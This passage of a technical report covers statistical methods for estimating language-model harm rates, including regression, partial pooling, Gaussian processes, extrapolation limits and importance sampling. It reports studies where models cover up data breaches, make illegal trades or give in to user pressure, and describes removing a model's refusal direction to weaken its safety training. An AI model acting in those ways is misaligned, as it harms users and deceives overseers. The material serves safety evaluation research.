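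To limit this, Järviniemi and colleagues judged each modification on randomly drawn combinations of factors and randomly chosen models, so they were raising the average rate rather than the rate at one favourite combination. This is only a partial remedy, because provocative values were drawn more often than less provocative ones. The researchers therefore got more feedback about the provocative values, which would tend to exaggerate the difference between the two. They think this bias is small. They also say that their environments were still optimised to produce misbehaviour, and that it is unclear how well the results carry over to more natural ones.

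### Effects that change with the baseline

If attributes add up on the log-odds scale, each one should multiply the odds by the same factor, whatever the values of the others. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity*, ran an experiment twice from different starting points, which allows a rough check of this.

The experiments put models in charge of simulated tasks in finance, healthcare, cybersecurity and coding, with three legitimate tools and three harmful ones. In one scenario, the harmful tools let the model cover up a data breach to save a contract. The harm rate is the share of runs that end with the model taking the final harmful step. The tests of Qwen3-235B, an open model from Alibaba, changed one factor at a time from a fixed baseline. In the main experiment, the harmful tools triggered warnings but still worked, and the baseline harm rate was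 70.3%. In an earlier experiment, the system blocked those tools outright, and the baseline rate was 79.7%. The table shows how much each change multiplied the odds of harm, calculated from the harm rates.

| Change from the baseline | Baseline with warnings | Baseline with blocking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low stakes instead of high | 3.2 | 0.55 |
| Told to maximise overall welfare | 32 | 0.33 |
| Told to be loyal and obedient | 5.5 | 0.59 |
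| Told to follow the rules strictly | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Goal implied, not stated | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| Told that it is responsible | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| Told that the user is responsible | 1.4 | 1.9 |

If the effects were additive, the two columns would match, apart from sampling error. The last four rows come fairly close. In the first three, the effects change direction. Lowering the stakes or adding an ethical instruction made harm more likely in one experiment and less likely in the other.

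The results also include a combination that was actually missing from the earlier experiment, warnings plus the instruction to maximise welfare. That experiment measured the baseline with blocking (79.7%) and with warnings (90.8%), and blocking plus the welfare instruction (56.8%). Adding log-odds from these three rates predicts 77% for the missing combination. The main experiment measured it and got 98.7%.

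Wang and colleagues suggest that the strictness of the environment reverses the effects. The data don't establish this, because the two experiments also gave different results for settings that should be identical. The baseline with warnings had a harm rate of 90.8% in the earlier experiment and 70.3% in the main one, and the baseline with blocking had 79.7% in one and 64.1% in the other. Even with only 100 runs per setting, chance would rarely produce the larger of these gaps, so something else probably changed between the experiments. One possibility is the scenario text. To vary the stakes, a language model writes a scenario with milder or graver consequences, and this may alter other things too.

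This explanation offers little reassurance to someone who wants to predict harm. Whether the blocking or an unrecorded attribute reversed the effects, a regression fitted to one experiment would have predicted the wrong direction for three of the seven changes in the other.

A cleaner test runs every combination of attributes. An, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Vulnerable to Preference-Undermining Attacks (PUA)?*, did this with five two-valued attributes, giving 32 combinations. One attribute was the system prompt, which told the model either to put accuracy first or to keep the user happy. The others were four kinds of pressure from the user: giving orders, insulting the model, making approval depend on the answer, and insisting that only the user's version of reality counts. They tested six models on about 30,000 multiple-choice questions, measuring how often the model answered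 correctly and, in a version where the user suggested a wrong answer, how often it gave in. Neither outcome is harm in the sense of this report, but the design is well suited to testing whether the attributes' effects add.

An and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that allowed the system prompt to interact with each kind of pressure. For the three open Qwen3 models, the effects of prompt and pressure on the log-odds of giving in were close to additive, and none of the twelve interactions was statistically significant. The interactions were large in Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to the fitted coefficients, insisting on the user's reality multiplied its odds of giving in by 3.6 under the accuracy prompt and by 0.42 under the pleasing prompt. A tester who skipped the combination of that pressure and the pleasing prompt, and estimated it by adding log-odds, would have predicted odds 8.5 times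 too high.

That mistake overestimates the risk, but others underestimate it. Making approval depend on the answer lowered GPT-5's odds of a correct answer by only 18% under the accuracy prompt, but by 83% under the pleasing prompt. Adding the separate effects of the two changes on the log-odds would have underestimated the odds of a wrong answer by a factor of 4.8, so the fourfold interaction in the worked example isn't unreasonably large.

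Additivity on one outcome doesn't guarantee it on another. In the same Qwen3 models, the effects on giving in were nearly additive, but the effects on accuracy showed clear interactions. Combining the pleasing prompt with insistence on the user's reality made the odds of a wrong answer 2.4 to 3.7 times what adding their separate effects would predict, depending on model size. An and colleagues didn't include interactions among the four kinds of pressure or hold out any combinations to test predictions of them, though their data would allow both.

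### Borrowing from better-tested groups

Regression can also help when a setting has little data. Suppose a tester has 1,000 outputs in each of several major languages but only ten in Swahili. Estimating Swahili's harm rate from those ten alone gives a very uncertain result, and treating all the languages as one assumes that their rates don't differ. *Partial pooling* is a compromise. A *hierarchical* model assumes that the languages' harm rates are draws from a common distribution and estimates that distribution from all the data. It then pulls each language's estimate towards the common average, more strongly when the language has less data.

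On the log-odds scale, the weight on a language's own data is roughly

w = τ²/(τ² + σ²)

where τ is how much languages really differ from one another and σ is the standard error of that language's own measurement. The common average gets the remaining weight, 1 − w.

A simpler version of the same idea works with counts. Suppose harm rates in the other languages average 2%, and they vary by an amount that gives this average about the same weight as 50 outputs. We then add 50 imaginary outputs, one of them harmful, to each language's data, so the estimate for a language with k harmful outputs out of n is (k + 1)/(n + 50).

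| Test result | Rate in the test alone | Estimate with partial pooling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 300 harmful out of 1,000 | 30% | 28.7% |
| 3 harmful out of 10 | 30% | 6.7% |
| 0 harmful out of 10 | 0% | 1.7% |
| no test | none | 2% |

These are good estimates if Swahili is much like the other languages. Ten clean outputs alone give an upper limit of 26% on the harm rate. Partial pooling lowers that limit to 5%, and the entire reduction comes from the other languages' data.

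If Swahili is unusual, partial pooling hides it. Suppose its true rate is 30% and three of the ten outputs are harmful. The pooled estimate is less than a quarter of the true rate, and its upper 95% limit is about 13%. The hierarchical model in effect treats the three harmful outputs as bad luck, because it gives a language only about one chance in 40 million of having a rate above 30%. With 1,000 outputs, the data would have outweighed this assumption. The danger is therefore greatest for groups that are both unusual and poorly tested. These probably tend to be the same groups, since a language with little test data may well have had little safety training data too. A tester should at least look at the raw counts before trusting the pooled estimates.

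The UK AI Security Institute offers the software package HiBayES (2025) for this kind of analysis. According to *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025), HiBayES fits multilevel regressions to the nested structure of an evaluation, uses partial pooling between the levels, and gives a probability distribution for each quantity instead of a single figure.

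Järviniemi and colleagues used HiBayES for their regressions, but they didn't use partial pooling for the effects of their factors. They mention in a footnote that it would have been more principled to let each model's sensitivity to a factor vary between environments around a typical value. A thousand samples from one environment would then have counted as only one piece of evidence about environments in general. They decided against partial pooling because they would have needed many more than eleven environments to get precise answers. Their intervals would have been wider, but would have more fairly reflected how much eleven environments can show about a new one.

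Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues object that HiBayES starts from deliberately vague assumptions, so testers can't include what they already know. Their own hierarchical model lets testers include this knowledge. Because people will disagree about it, the method runs the analysis under a set of starting assumptions and reports the range of answers. In the Swahili example, the common distribution counted as much as 50 extra outputs. If someone thinks languages vary more, so that it should count as only ten, the estimate for three harmful outputs out of ten rises from 6.7% to 16%. Reporting both figures shows that the estimate depends mostly on an opinion about how much languages differ.

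Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2026) tested a related method on security data in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*. They used four sets of attacks from Garak, an open-source tool for probing language models, and ran each prompt 25 times on two small models, Pythia-2.8B and Mamba-2.8B. Their method clusters prompts by similarity of meaning, with the number of clusters determined from the data, and gives all the prompts in a cluster the same success rate. This is complete pooling within clusters and no pooling between them.

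They then predicted results for prompts they had kept out of the fit. Compared with using one shared rate for all prompts, or a separate rate for each, clustering cut the average error by between 4% and 73%. The largest gain was on attacks that try to get the model to output control codes for a computer terminal, and the smallest was on instructions hidden in a text for translation. On the control-code attacks, a plain average gave success rates of 31% for Mamba and 21% for Pythia, while clustering by meaning gave 26% and 24%. With clusters labelled by hand, the order reversed, to 20% for Mamba and 23% for Pythia. The plain average had counted large groups of near-identical prompts as if each prompt were separate evidence.

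Llewellyn and colleagues did test prediction, but on an easy version of the problem, because they split the data so that each cluster appeared both in the fit and among the prompts to be predicted. Their results show that a few attacks of one kind help to predict others of the same kind, but not that one can predict a kind of attack that nobody has tried.

### Filling in a grid of templates and questions

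Many evaluations form a grid, with wordings, or *templates*, down one side and questions along the other. Running every question in every template takes a lot of compute. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced PromptEval, which runs a small share of the question-template pairs and estimates the results for the rest. The method is based on *item response theory*, which psychologists developed for exams in which different students answer different questions.

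In its simplest form, the probability that template i gets a correct answer to question j is

P = 1/(1 + e^−(θᵢ − βⱼ))

where θᵢ measures how well the template works and βⱼ how hard the question is. For a safety test, one can read "correct" as "harmful". The score for a template is then the average over all the questions, using the actual result for each pair that somebody ran and the predicted probability for each pair that nobody did.

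This is additive logistic regression again. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to a severe request 1% of the time in a plain template and 4% of the time in a role-play template. For a mild request, the rate in the plain template is 5%. The formula then predicts a rate of 18% for the missing combination, the mild request in the role-play template. A larger grid helps to estimate θ and β because it pairs each template with many questions, but the formula still has no term for a template that works unusually well on a particular question.

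Maia Polo and colleagues tested the method on three capability benchmarks. On MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, they could accurately estimate how performance was distributed over 100 templates with as many runs as it normally takes to test two. That is 2% of the grid, or about two runs per question. It is hard to judge a question's difficulty from so few runs, so PromptEval can also use features of the templates and questions, such as text embeddings, to share information between similar ones. Maia Polo and colleagues prove that the estimated distribution approaches the true one as the numbers of templates and questions grow, if the equation is right.

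Maia Polo and colleagues are interested in the whole distribution because different people care about different parts of it. The median describes a typical template, and the bottom 5% describes what a user with no skill at writing prompts may get. In a safety test, the few templates with the highest harm rates would be of most interest. Estimates for one model's templates may not help much with the next model, since Maia Polo and colleagues cite earlier work in which the templates that suited one model were only weakly related to those that suited another.

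For averages, the missing interaction term may not matter much. If a template works better than predicted on some questions and worse on others, the errors mostly cancel out over thousands of questions. But they matter to a tester who wants to know which requests get a harmful answer, or whether any template gets one for a given request. The rewording experiment by Zhou and colleagues suggests that this is a serious limitation for safety tests. The formula would give a lower θ to the rewordings that cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's average rate, and so predict that they are safer for every request. Yet rewording also led to harmful answers to some requests that had looked safe in their standard form.

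## How far can estimates go between and beyond the tested values of a numerical setting?

Temperature and conversation length are numbers, unlike the presence or absence of a threat in a prompt. A tester can therefore measure how far an untested value lies from the tested ones, and can assume that the harm rate changes little over a short distance. That assumption is often enough for a usable estimate between two tested values. Well beyond the last tested value, it no longer helps, and the estimate depends mainly on which statistical model the tester chose.

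### Predicting from nearby measurements

Suppose a tester has measured a language model's rate of harm as 0.7% at temperature 0 and 12% at temperature 1, or −5 and −2 in log-odds. The tester wants to estimate the rates at temperatures 0.5 and 2. The simplest method is to draw a straight line through the two points on the log-odds scale, as logistic regression does, but the curves measured for real models are often not straight.

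A *Gaussian process* doesn't fix the shape of the curve in advance. It treats the log-odds at all settings as random quantities with a joint normal distribution, in which nearby settings tend to have similar values, and then works out what the measurements imply for the rest. Engineers often use one as a *surrogate model*, a cheap statistical model that stands in for expensive tests. The tester has to choose three things before seeing any results:

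- The *prior mean* m is the value the tester would expect without any measurements. Here it is −3, a harm rate of 4.7%.
- The *kernel* k(x, x′) determines how closely the log-odds at two settings move together. Here it is e^(−|x − x′|/ℓ), where ℓ is the *length scale*, the distance over which the correlation falls to 37%. With ℓ = 1, the correlation is 0.61 between temperatures 0 and 0.5, and 0.37 between 0 and 1.
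- The *prior variance* determines how far the log-odds typically stray from the prior mean. Here it is 1.

Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, give the standard formulas for the predicted mean and variance at a new setting x:

μ(x) = m + k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ (y − m)

v(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ k(x)

Here, y is the list of measured log-odds, K is the table of kernel values between every pair of measured settings, and k(x) is the list of kernel values between x and each measured setting.

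The first formula is simpler than it looks. It starts from the prior mean and adds a weighted share of each measurement's departure from it. The measurement at temperature 0 is 2 below the prior mean, and the one at temperature 1 is 1 above it. At 0.5, which is equally far from both, each gets a weight of 0.61/(1 + 0.37) = 0.44. The prediction is therefore

−3 + 0.44 × (−2) + 0.44 × 1 = −3.44

which is a harm rate of 3.1%. The variance is 1 − 2 × 0.61 × 0.44 = 0.46, and the 95% interval runs from 0.8% to 11%. The straight line gives log-odds of −3.5 and a rate of 2.9%, so the two methods practically agree.

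At temperature 2, the measurement at 0 gets no weight, because this kernel uses only the nearest measurement on each side, and the measurement at 1 gets a weight of 0.37. The prediction is −3 + 0.37 = −2.63, a harm rate of 6.7%, with a variance of 0.86 and a 95% interval from about 1% to 31%. The straight line rises by another 3 to +1, a harm rate of 73%.

The two methods disagree because they extrapolate differently. The Gaussian process's weights shrink with distance from the tested settings, so its prediction returns to the prior mean. At temperature 5 it predicts 4.8%, close to the 4.7% that the tester assumed at the start. The line keeps the same slope, so it predicts more than 99.99% at that temperature. Nobody tested a temperature above 1, so no evidence supports either figure.

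The Gaussian process makes the more dangerous error if the rate keeps rising. It predicts a rate of 6.7% at temperature 2, about half the rate measured at temperature 1, even though the rate had been rising. A tester who reported that figure as the result of a statistical analysis would mostly be reporting the prior mean.

### How much of the answer comes from the assumptions

The line and the process are only two of the many models that pass exactly through both measurements. The table adds three more.

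| Model | Rate at 0.5 | Rate at 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Straight line on the log-odds scale | 2.9% | 73% |
| Straight line on the rate itself | 6.3% | 23% |
| Gaussian process, prior mean −3 | 3.1% | 6.7% |
| Gaussian process, prior mean 0 | 4.3% | 32% |
| Gaussian process, prior mean −3, smoother kernel | 2.8% | 19% |

The smoother kernel, the squared exponential, is e^(−(x − x′)²/2). It favours curves without sharp corners, so the prediction keeps rising past temperature 1 before turning back towards the prior mean. The highest estimate is just over twice the lowest between the measurements, but eleven times the lowest at temperature 2.

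Moss and colleagues mainly apply their method to a neural network that finds the runway in camera images from an aircraft, and they vary the angle of the approach and the distance to the runway. An aircraft company is using the method to support its application for certification by the US aviation regulator. Moss and colleagues set the prior mean to 0 on the log-odds scale, a failure rate of 50%, to express that they know nothing about failures in advance. A region far from every test therefore gets a predicted failure rate near 50%. That will usually be too pessimistic, but a region doesn't look safe just because it wasn't tested. A tester who instead sets the prior mean to the model's average harm rate is assuming that untested regions have that average rate.

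Like the estimate, the interval depends on the tester's assumptions, and it is correct only if the kernel and the variance are. If the tester had assumed a prior standard deviation of 3 instead of 1, the prediction at temperature 2 would still be 6.7%, but the 95% interval would run from 0.03% to 94%. Two measurements are too few to determine which assumption is right, although these two are about three times as probable with the larger value.

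The formula for the variance doesn't contain y, so the width of the interval on the log-odds scale depends on where the tester ran the tests, not on the results. A result far out of line with its neighbours leaves the interval as wide as an unremarkable one would, unless the tester uses the results to choose a new kernel. This is the model-form error that a missing interaction term causes in regression, but it is easier to overlook here because a Gaussian process's interval visibly widens away from the data.

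A test that finds no harmful outputs causes a separate problem. If none of the 100 outputs at temperature 0 was harmful, the log-odds there are minus infinity, and the formulas don't work with an infinite value. Moss and colleagues replace a rate of zero with a small number ε. A tester who counts the result as half a harmful output gets log-odds of −5.3 at temperature 0 and a prediction of 2.7% at 0.5. If the tester instead treats it as a rate of one in 100,000, the log-odds are −11.5 and the prediction is 0.18%, fifteen times lower from the same data. Fitting the process to the counts, using the binomial distribution, avoids this arbitrary choice. It also accounts for the sampling error in each measurement, which the worked example leaves out.

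### A peak between two measurements

Both models could be wrong at temperature 0.5 even though they agree there, because both assume that nothing unusual happens between the measurements. The political scientists King and Zeng point out in *When Can History Be Our Guide?* (2007) that without any assumption, the curve between two data points "could go anywhere".

Suppose the true log-odds of harm rise in a straight line from −5 at temperature 0 to −2 at temperature 1, except for a peak at 0.625 where the harm rate reaches 50%. The rate returns to the line within 0.1 on either side of the peak. With measurements at 0 and 1, both methods predict a rate of about 4% at 0.625, and the Gaussian process's 95% interval runs from 1% to 14%.

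The tester now adds tests at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. All three lie outside the peak, so their results fall almost exactly on the line. The extra tests leave the prediction at 0.625 at about 4% and narrow its interval to between 2% and 8%, although the true rate there is 50%.

A shorter length scale would widen the intervals between measurements. With ℓ = 0.05, the interval at 0.625 runs from 0.7% to 25%, which is better but still doesn't include the true value. The tester would also have no reason to choose such a short length scale, since all five results lie almost exactly on a line.

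A peak this narrow is perhaps unlikely for temperature, since a small change in temperature changes the probability of each token only slightly. It seems more plausible for a setting such as conversation length, where a model may behave differently once the system prompt is too far back to have much influence. A tester has to judge how likely such a peak is from knowledge of how the setting works, or from tests spaced more closely than the narrowest peak that would matter.

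### The Challenger launch

A well-known extrapolation of a failure rate concerns the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded less than two minutes after its launch on January 28, 1986, killing everyone on board. Rubber seals called O-rings were supposed to keep hot gas from escaping through the joints of the booster rockets. On the evening before the launch, engineers discussed whether the cold, forecast at 31°F, would stop the seals from working.

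*The Flight of the Space Shuttle Challenger* (Simonoff, 1999), a teaching text, works through the O-ring data and refers readers to a fuller analysis by Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley (1989). Engineers had examined the six O-rings from each of 23 earlier flights, which had taken off at temperatures from 53°F to 81°F. The Challenger launch was going to be 22 degrees colder than any of these flights, which covered a range of only 28 degrees.

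Simonoff's logistic regression gives the log-odds of damage to one ring as

5.085 − 0.1156 × temperature

The estimated chance of damage is 26% at 53°F and 82% at 31°F. The 95% interval at 31°F, calculated from the same regression, runs from 16% to 99%.

The true uncertainty is greater, because the interval assumes the logistic curve is correct. A least-squares straight line through the raw damage rates gives 20% at 53°F, 6 points below the logistic curve, but 37% at 31°F, 45 points below it. The estimate also depends heavily on single flights. One flight at 75°F had two damaged rings, with a different kind of damage from the others. When Simonoff leaves it out, the estimate at 31°F rises to 96%.

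Although these figures differ widely, they all support the same decision. Even at 16% per ring, the chance of damage to at least one of the six rings would be about 65% if the rings fail independently, whereas only seven of the 23 earlier flights (30%) had any damage. Damage doesn't always lead to disaster, since all those flights came back, but an extrapolation can be a good reason to stop even when it is too uncertain to give a usable number.

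The engineers' discussion went wrong in a more basic way than the choice of curve. According to Simonoff, one of the arguments that night considered only the seven flights with damage. Two rings had been damaged at 53°F and two at 75°F, with one each on the flights in between, so temperature seemed not to matter. Adding the sixteen flights without damage shows that damage was more common in the cold. All four flights below 65°F had damaged rings, compared with three of the nineteen above it. A safety tester makes the same mistake by recording the sampling temperatures of harmful outputs without counting the harmless outputs at each temperature.

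Later statisticians have objected to using logistic regression here at all. Maranzano and Krzysztofowicz (2008), in *Bayesian Reanalysis of the Challenger O‐Ring Data*, argue that such regressions are inherently unsuited to forecasts outside the sampled range. Their model combines the data with engineers' judgement and gives a separate probability for each hypothesis about how strongly temperature affects the rings. Fygenson (2008), in *Modeling and Predicting Extrapolated Probabilities with Outlooks*, holds that data cannot settle which model applies beyond their range. He has the decision maker choose how pessimistic to be, then calculates the resulting probabilities.

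Neither approach adds evidence about 31°F, but both make the judgement explicit, whereas logistic regression leaves it implicit in the choice of equation. For the language model in the worked example, a tester could likewise report that the rate at temperature 2 is 7%, 32% or 73%, depending on which of three stated assumptions is true.

### The edge of the data

With one numerical setting, anybody can see whether a new value lies outside the tested range. With several settings, the equivalent of the range is the *convex hull* of the measured settings, the area inside the stretched rubber band. A new setting x lies in the hull if it is a weighted average of the measured ones:

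x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ, with every weight at least 0 and all of them adding up to 1

Suppose a tester has measured a model at temperature 0 in conversations of 1 message and of 21 messages, and at temperature 1 in conversations of 1 message. Temperature 0.5 with 11 messages is in the hull because it is halfway between the second and third settings. To reach temperature 1 with 21 messages, the tester has to add the second and third settings and subtract the first. The weights are 1, 1 and −1, which add up to 1, but the negative weight means this setting is outside the hull.

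The sign of the weights matters because a linear model that fits the measurements uses these weights to combine the measured log-odds. Inside the hull, its prediction is a weighted average of the measured values, so it can't be higher than all of them. Outside the hull, negative weights can push the prediction well outside the measured range. Adding log-odds to fill in a missing combination of two attributes uses exactly these weights.

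King and Zeng (2006), in *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals*, propose the hull as a warning line. Their concern is *model dependence*, which they define as the difference between the predictions of two models that fit the data about equally well. Call the models g₁ and g₂, and let x* be a point among the data where they agree. If the slope of g₁ is never steeper than L₁ and the slope of g₂ never steeper than L₂, then moving from x* to x can change the first prediction by at most L₁ times the distance and the second by at most L₂ times the distance. It follows that

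|g₁(x) − g₂(x)| ≤ (L₁ + L₂) × |x − x*|

The possible disagreement grows in proportion to the distance from the data. In the temperature example, the line and the Gaussian process agree at temperature 1. Beyond it, the line's slope is 3 and the process's slope is at most 1 in magnitude, so at temperature 2 they can differ by up to 4 on the log-odds scale, and they actually differ by 3.6.

King and Zeng use data on countries to show how the hull identifies extrapolation. They ask what would have happened if Canada had become an autocracy in 1996, or Poland in 1990. Any regression can produce an estimate for both cases. Poland as an autocracy lies inside the hull, but Canada as an autocracy lies outside it because no autocracy in the data resembled Canada in other respects. Looking for a better model doesn't help with Canada, since there are no data in that region for comparing models. King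 and Zeng conclude that the researcher needs better data, a better theory or a different question.

King and Zeng's proof only gives an upper limit on how far two models can disagree, so it doesn't show that a distant prediction is wrong. Two models that nearly agree close to the data can also both be wrong, because the true curve may have a peak that both miss. The limit on the slopes also excludes curves that jump, as King and Zeng acknowledge. That restriction is mild in political science, but a language model's harm rate may well jump at some level of severity, and then a prediction well inside the hull can be just as wrong as one far outside it.

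Someone who knows the true form of the curve can extrapolate safely. A later reply to critics, *Empirical versus Theoretical Claims about Extreme Counterfactuals*, accepts this but argues that researchers usually don't know the form, and that the check is meant to test the effect of an assumption rather than assume that effect away. Testers of language models surely don't know the form either, since no theory specifies how the log-odds of harm should depend on temperature.

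### When almost every new point lies outside

A hull check is useful only if some new points pass it, and in high dimensions almost none do. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun put the threshold for this at about 100 dimensions in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*.

Suppose points are drawn at random from a ball in d dimensions. A theorem shows that a new point has a good chance of lying in the hull of the earlier ones only if there are more than about 2^(d/2)/d of them. The theorem describes the limit as d grows, but as a rough guide it gives 11 trillion points when d is 100. The geometric reason, given in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020), is that nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional object lies close to its surface. The outer tenth of the radius holds 19% of the area of a flat disc but 99.997% of the volume of a 100-dimensional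 ball, so most new points land near the surface, outside the hull of the earlier ones.

Real data behave in much the same way. Balestriero and colleagues studied images from the ImageNet collection, using a trained neural network that represents each image as a list of 512 numbers. When they used 10 of those numbers, chosen at random, 90% of the test images fell inside the hull of a million training images. This fell to 26% with 20 numbers and 1% with 30.

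New points can fall outside the hull of the tested points even when the data vary in only a few ways. Balestriero and colleagues tested this with points along a single curve that winds through many dimensions. New points on the curve still fell outside the hull, because the relevant dimension is that of the smallest flat space that contains the whole curve. But if we describe each point by its position along the curve, a new point lies between two old ones. Whether a prediction is an interpolation therefore depends on how we describe the setting. For example, a prompt of severity 3 lies inside the range of a test that covered severities 1 to 5, but the same prompt, described by the hundreds of numbers in its text embedding, almost certainly lies outside the hull.

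This largely explains why King and Zeng reach such different conclusions from Balestriero and colleagues. King and Zeng's check covers a short list of variables that the researcher picks, and they say its result holds only for that list. The short list makes the check workable, but the check can't detect problems with attributes that aren't on it.

Balestriero and colleagues also conclude that there is no need to avoid extrapolation, since image classifiers work extremely well on points outside the hull. That conclusion is harder to apply to safety tests. The test images came from the same collections as the training images, and researchers had the correct label for each, so they could check the classifiers' accuracy outside the hull directly. A tester who has tested temperatures only up to 1 and wants the harm rate at 2 has no results to check against. As with the question about Canada,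 the data contain nothing similar.

Two-dimensional maps of high-dimensional data, which analysts often use to see what a test has covered, can be misleading. Balestriero and colleagues used eight popular methods to map the corners of a high-dimensional cube, none of which lies in the hull of the others. The maps wrongly showed many corners surrounded by others. A new prompt that appears in the middle of the tested ones on such a map may therefore lie outside their hull.

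The hull check also fails when there are few measurements. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* points out that with more dimensions than measurements, the hull is flat, like a sheet of paper in a room, and a new point almost never lies exactly on it.

### Measuring distance instead

If nearly every new setting is outside the hull, a tester can still measure how far outside it is. *Over-parameterization* (2022) finds that in image classification, all the test images lie outside the hull of the training images, but only by a limited distance. Instead of using the hull, Cen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models*, define how far a text lies from a language model's training data as its distance to the nearest training text, measured for example by the number of tokens that differ.

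King and Zeng recommend using a distance as well as the hull, to catch points that lie inside the hull but far from most measurements. They use a version of *Gower's distance*, which works for both numbers and yes-or-no attributes. It is the difference between two settings on each attribute, divided by that attribute's range in the data and averaged over all attributes. As a rule of thumb, they count the share of the data that lies closer to the new point than the average distance between two data points. About a quarter of the data was close by for Poland as an autocracy, and almost none for Canada. The average difference in temperature between two of the 23 shuttle flights is 8 degrees, and the nearest flight to the planned launch was 22 degrees away, so none would count as close.

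The variance of a Gaussian process can serve the same purpose. In the temperature example, the measurements reduce the variance to 46% of its prior value at temperature 0.5, but only to 86% at temperature 2. A tester can report these percentages next to the estimates to show how little the tests contributed to the estimate at temperature 2, though the percentages again depend on the kernel.

Gower's distance weights every attribute equally, which can be badly misleading for language models. With twelve attributes, two scenarios that differ only in the company name are only 1/12, or 0.08, apart, yet the company name greatly changed how often Llama 3.3 70B made the illegal trade. A Gaussian process can do better by giving each attribute its own length scale, short for attributes that change the harm rate a lot and long for the rest. Testers can estimate these length scales from their results,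 but only for attributes they varied. If nobody recorded the company name, two settings can have a distance of zero and still have very different harm rates.

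## Can harm too rare to observe be estimated from a less safe version of the model?

Regression and Gaussian processes both need some harmful outputs, and a well-trained model may not produce any during testing. If one in 100,000 of a model's outputs is harmful, a test of 100 outputs has a 99.9% chance of finding none. A test of 100,000 outputs still has a 37% chance of finding none, and measuring the rate with a standard error of about 30% of its value takes a million outputs.

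Clean results like this are common. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) cites an evaluation in which researchers ran a version of OpenAI's o4-mini 2,800 times and never saw the misbehaviour they were looking for.

Misbehaviour that is too rare to observe in a model may be common in a version with less safety training. Developers usually have such versions, and anyone who has a model's weights (the numbers that define it) can undo some of its safety training. A tester can measure how often the misbehaviour occurs in the less safe version, for which 1,000 outputs may be enough, and use that rate to estimate the rate in the original.

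### Reweighting the harmful outputs

*Importance sampling* is a standard statistical method for working back. The tester samples k outputs from the less safe version and has the judge label them as usual. But a harmful output doesn't count as 1. It counts as the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the less safe one. Write p(y) for the probability that the original produces output y, q(y) for the probability that the less safe version does, and h(y) for the judge's label, which is 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. The estimate of the original's harm rate is

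r̂ = (1/k) · Σ h(yᵢ) · p(yᵢ)/q(yᵢ)

If the less safe version is 5,000 times as likely as the original to give a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as 1/5,000 of a harmful output.

The estimate is unbiased, which means that it is right on average over many repetitions. An output y turns up with probability q(y) and then contributes h(y) · p(y)/q(y), so q cancels:

Σ q(y) · h(y) · p(y)/q(y) = Σ h(y) · p(y) = r

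The cancellation fails where q(y) is zero, because an output that is never sampled adds nothing to the estimate. The less safe version must therefore be able to produce every harmful output that the original can, or the estimate will be too low on average.

Being right on average is a weaker guarantee than it sounds. Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 times, either as plain instructions or as instructions inside a story. For simplicity, each form counts as a single output.

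| Form of the harmful answer | Original | Less safe version A | Less safe version B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain instructions | 1 in 100,000 | 5% | 50% |
| Instructions inside a story | 9 in 100,000 | 45% | 1 in 100,000 |

With version A, both forms get a weight of 0.0002. About 500 of 1,000 outputs are harmful, so the estimate is 500 × 0.0002/1,000, or one in 10,000, with a standard error of about 3% of that figure. The tester would need ten million outputs from the original for the same precision.

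Version B does harm just as often, but nearly always by giving plain instructions, which the original rarely does. Harmful outputs get a weight of 0.00002 if they are plain instructions and 9 if they are stories. In 99 out of 100 tests of this size, no story turns up, and the estimate is about one in 100,000, a tenth of the true rate. In the remaining test, a story turns up and the estimate is 0.9%, 90 times the true rate. The estimates are right only when averaged over many tests. The standard error doesn't reveal the problem in the 99 tests, because all 500 or so harmful outputs have the same weight and it is again about 3%.

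Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the variance of the estimate into two parts:

variance = (r²/k) · [(1 − s)/s + D/s]

The share of the less safe version's outputs that are harmful is s, and D measures how differently harm is distributed across the two models' outputs. D is the average of (r − 1)² over the less safe version's harmful outputs, where r is an output's share of the original's harm divided by its share of the less safe version's harm. D is zero for version A and about 40,500 for version B, though s is nearly the same for both. With 1,000 outputs from version B, the standard error is nine times the harm rate, nearly three times the error from sampling the original instead.

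As Yang and colleagues point out, a tester can't rely on the sample to measure D, because the outputs that contribute most to it are the ones the less safe version hardly ever produces. The problem is worse for long outputs, because the weight of a whole output is the product of the ratios for its tokens. If the original is 10% more likely than the less safe version to pick each of 200 tokens, the weight is 1.1²⁰⁰, or about 190 million.

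The ideal less safe version would produce only harmful outputs, in the same proportions as the original does. Every weight would then equal r, so a single output would give r exactly. Nobody can build that version without already knowing r, but we can look for one that produces more harm of the same kind as the original.

### Building the less safe version

Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to the harmful requests they had also put to the original models 10,000 times each. They made a model less safe by removing the *refusal direction* from its activations (the numbers it computes internally while processing text), which makes it refuse much less. They calculated this direction by taking the difference between the model's average activations on 128 harmful prompts and on 128 harmless ones.

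Removing all of it would also take the model further from the original, which inflates the weights. Angell and colleagues therefore removed only part of it and used two other methods to stay close to the original. *Mixing* blends some of the original's token probabilities into those of the altered model, so that the mixture can produce anything the original can. With *switching*, the altered model generates only the first few tokens and the original generates the remaining tokens. After the switch, the ratio for every token is 1, so the weight stops changing. They used an automated search over a tenth of the requests to choose how much to remove, how much to mix and when to switch, then used the same settings for all the requests to a given model.

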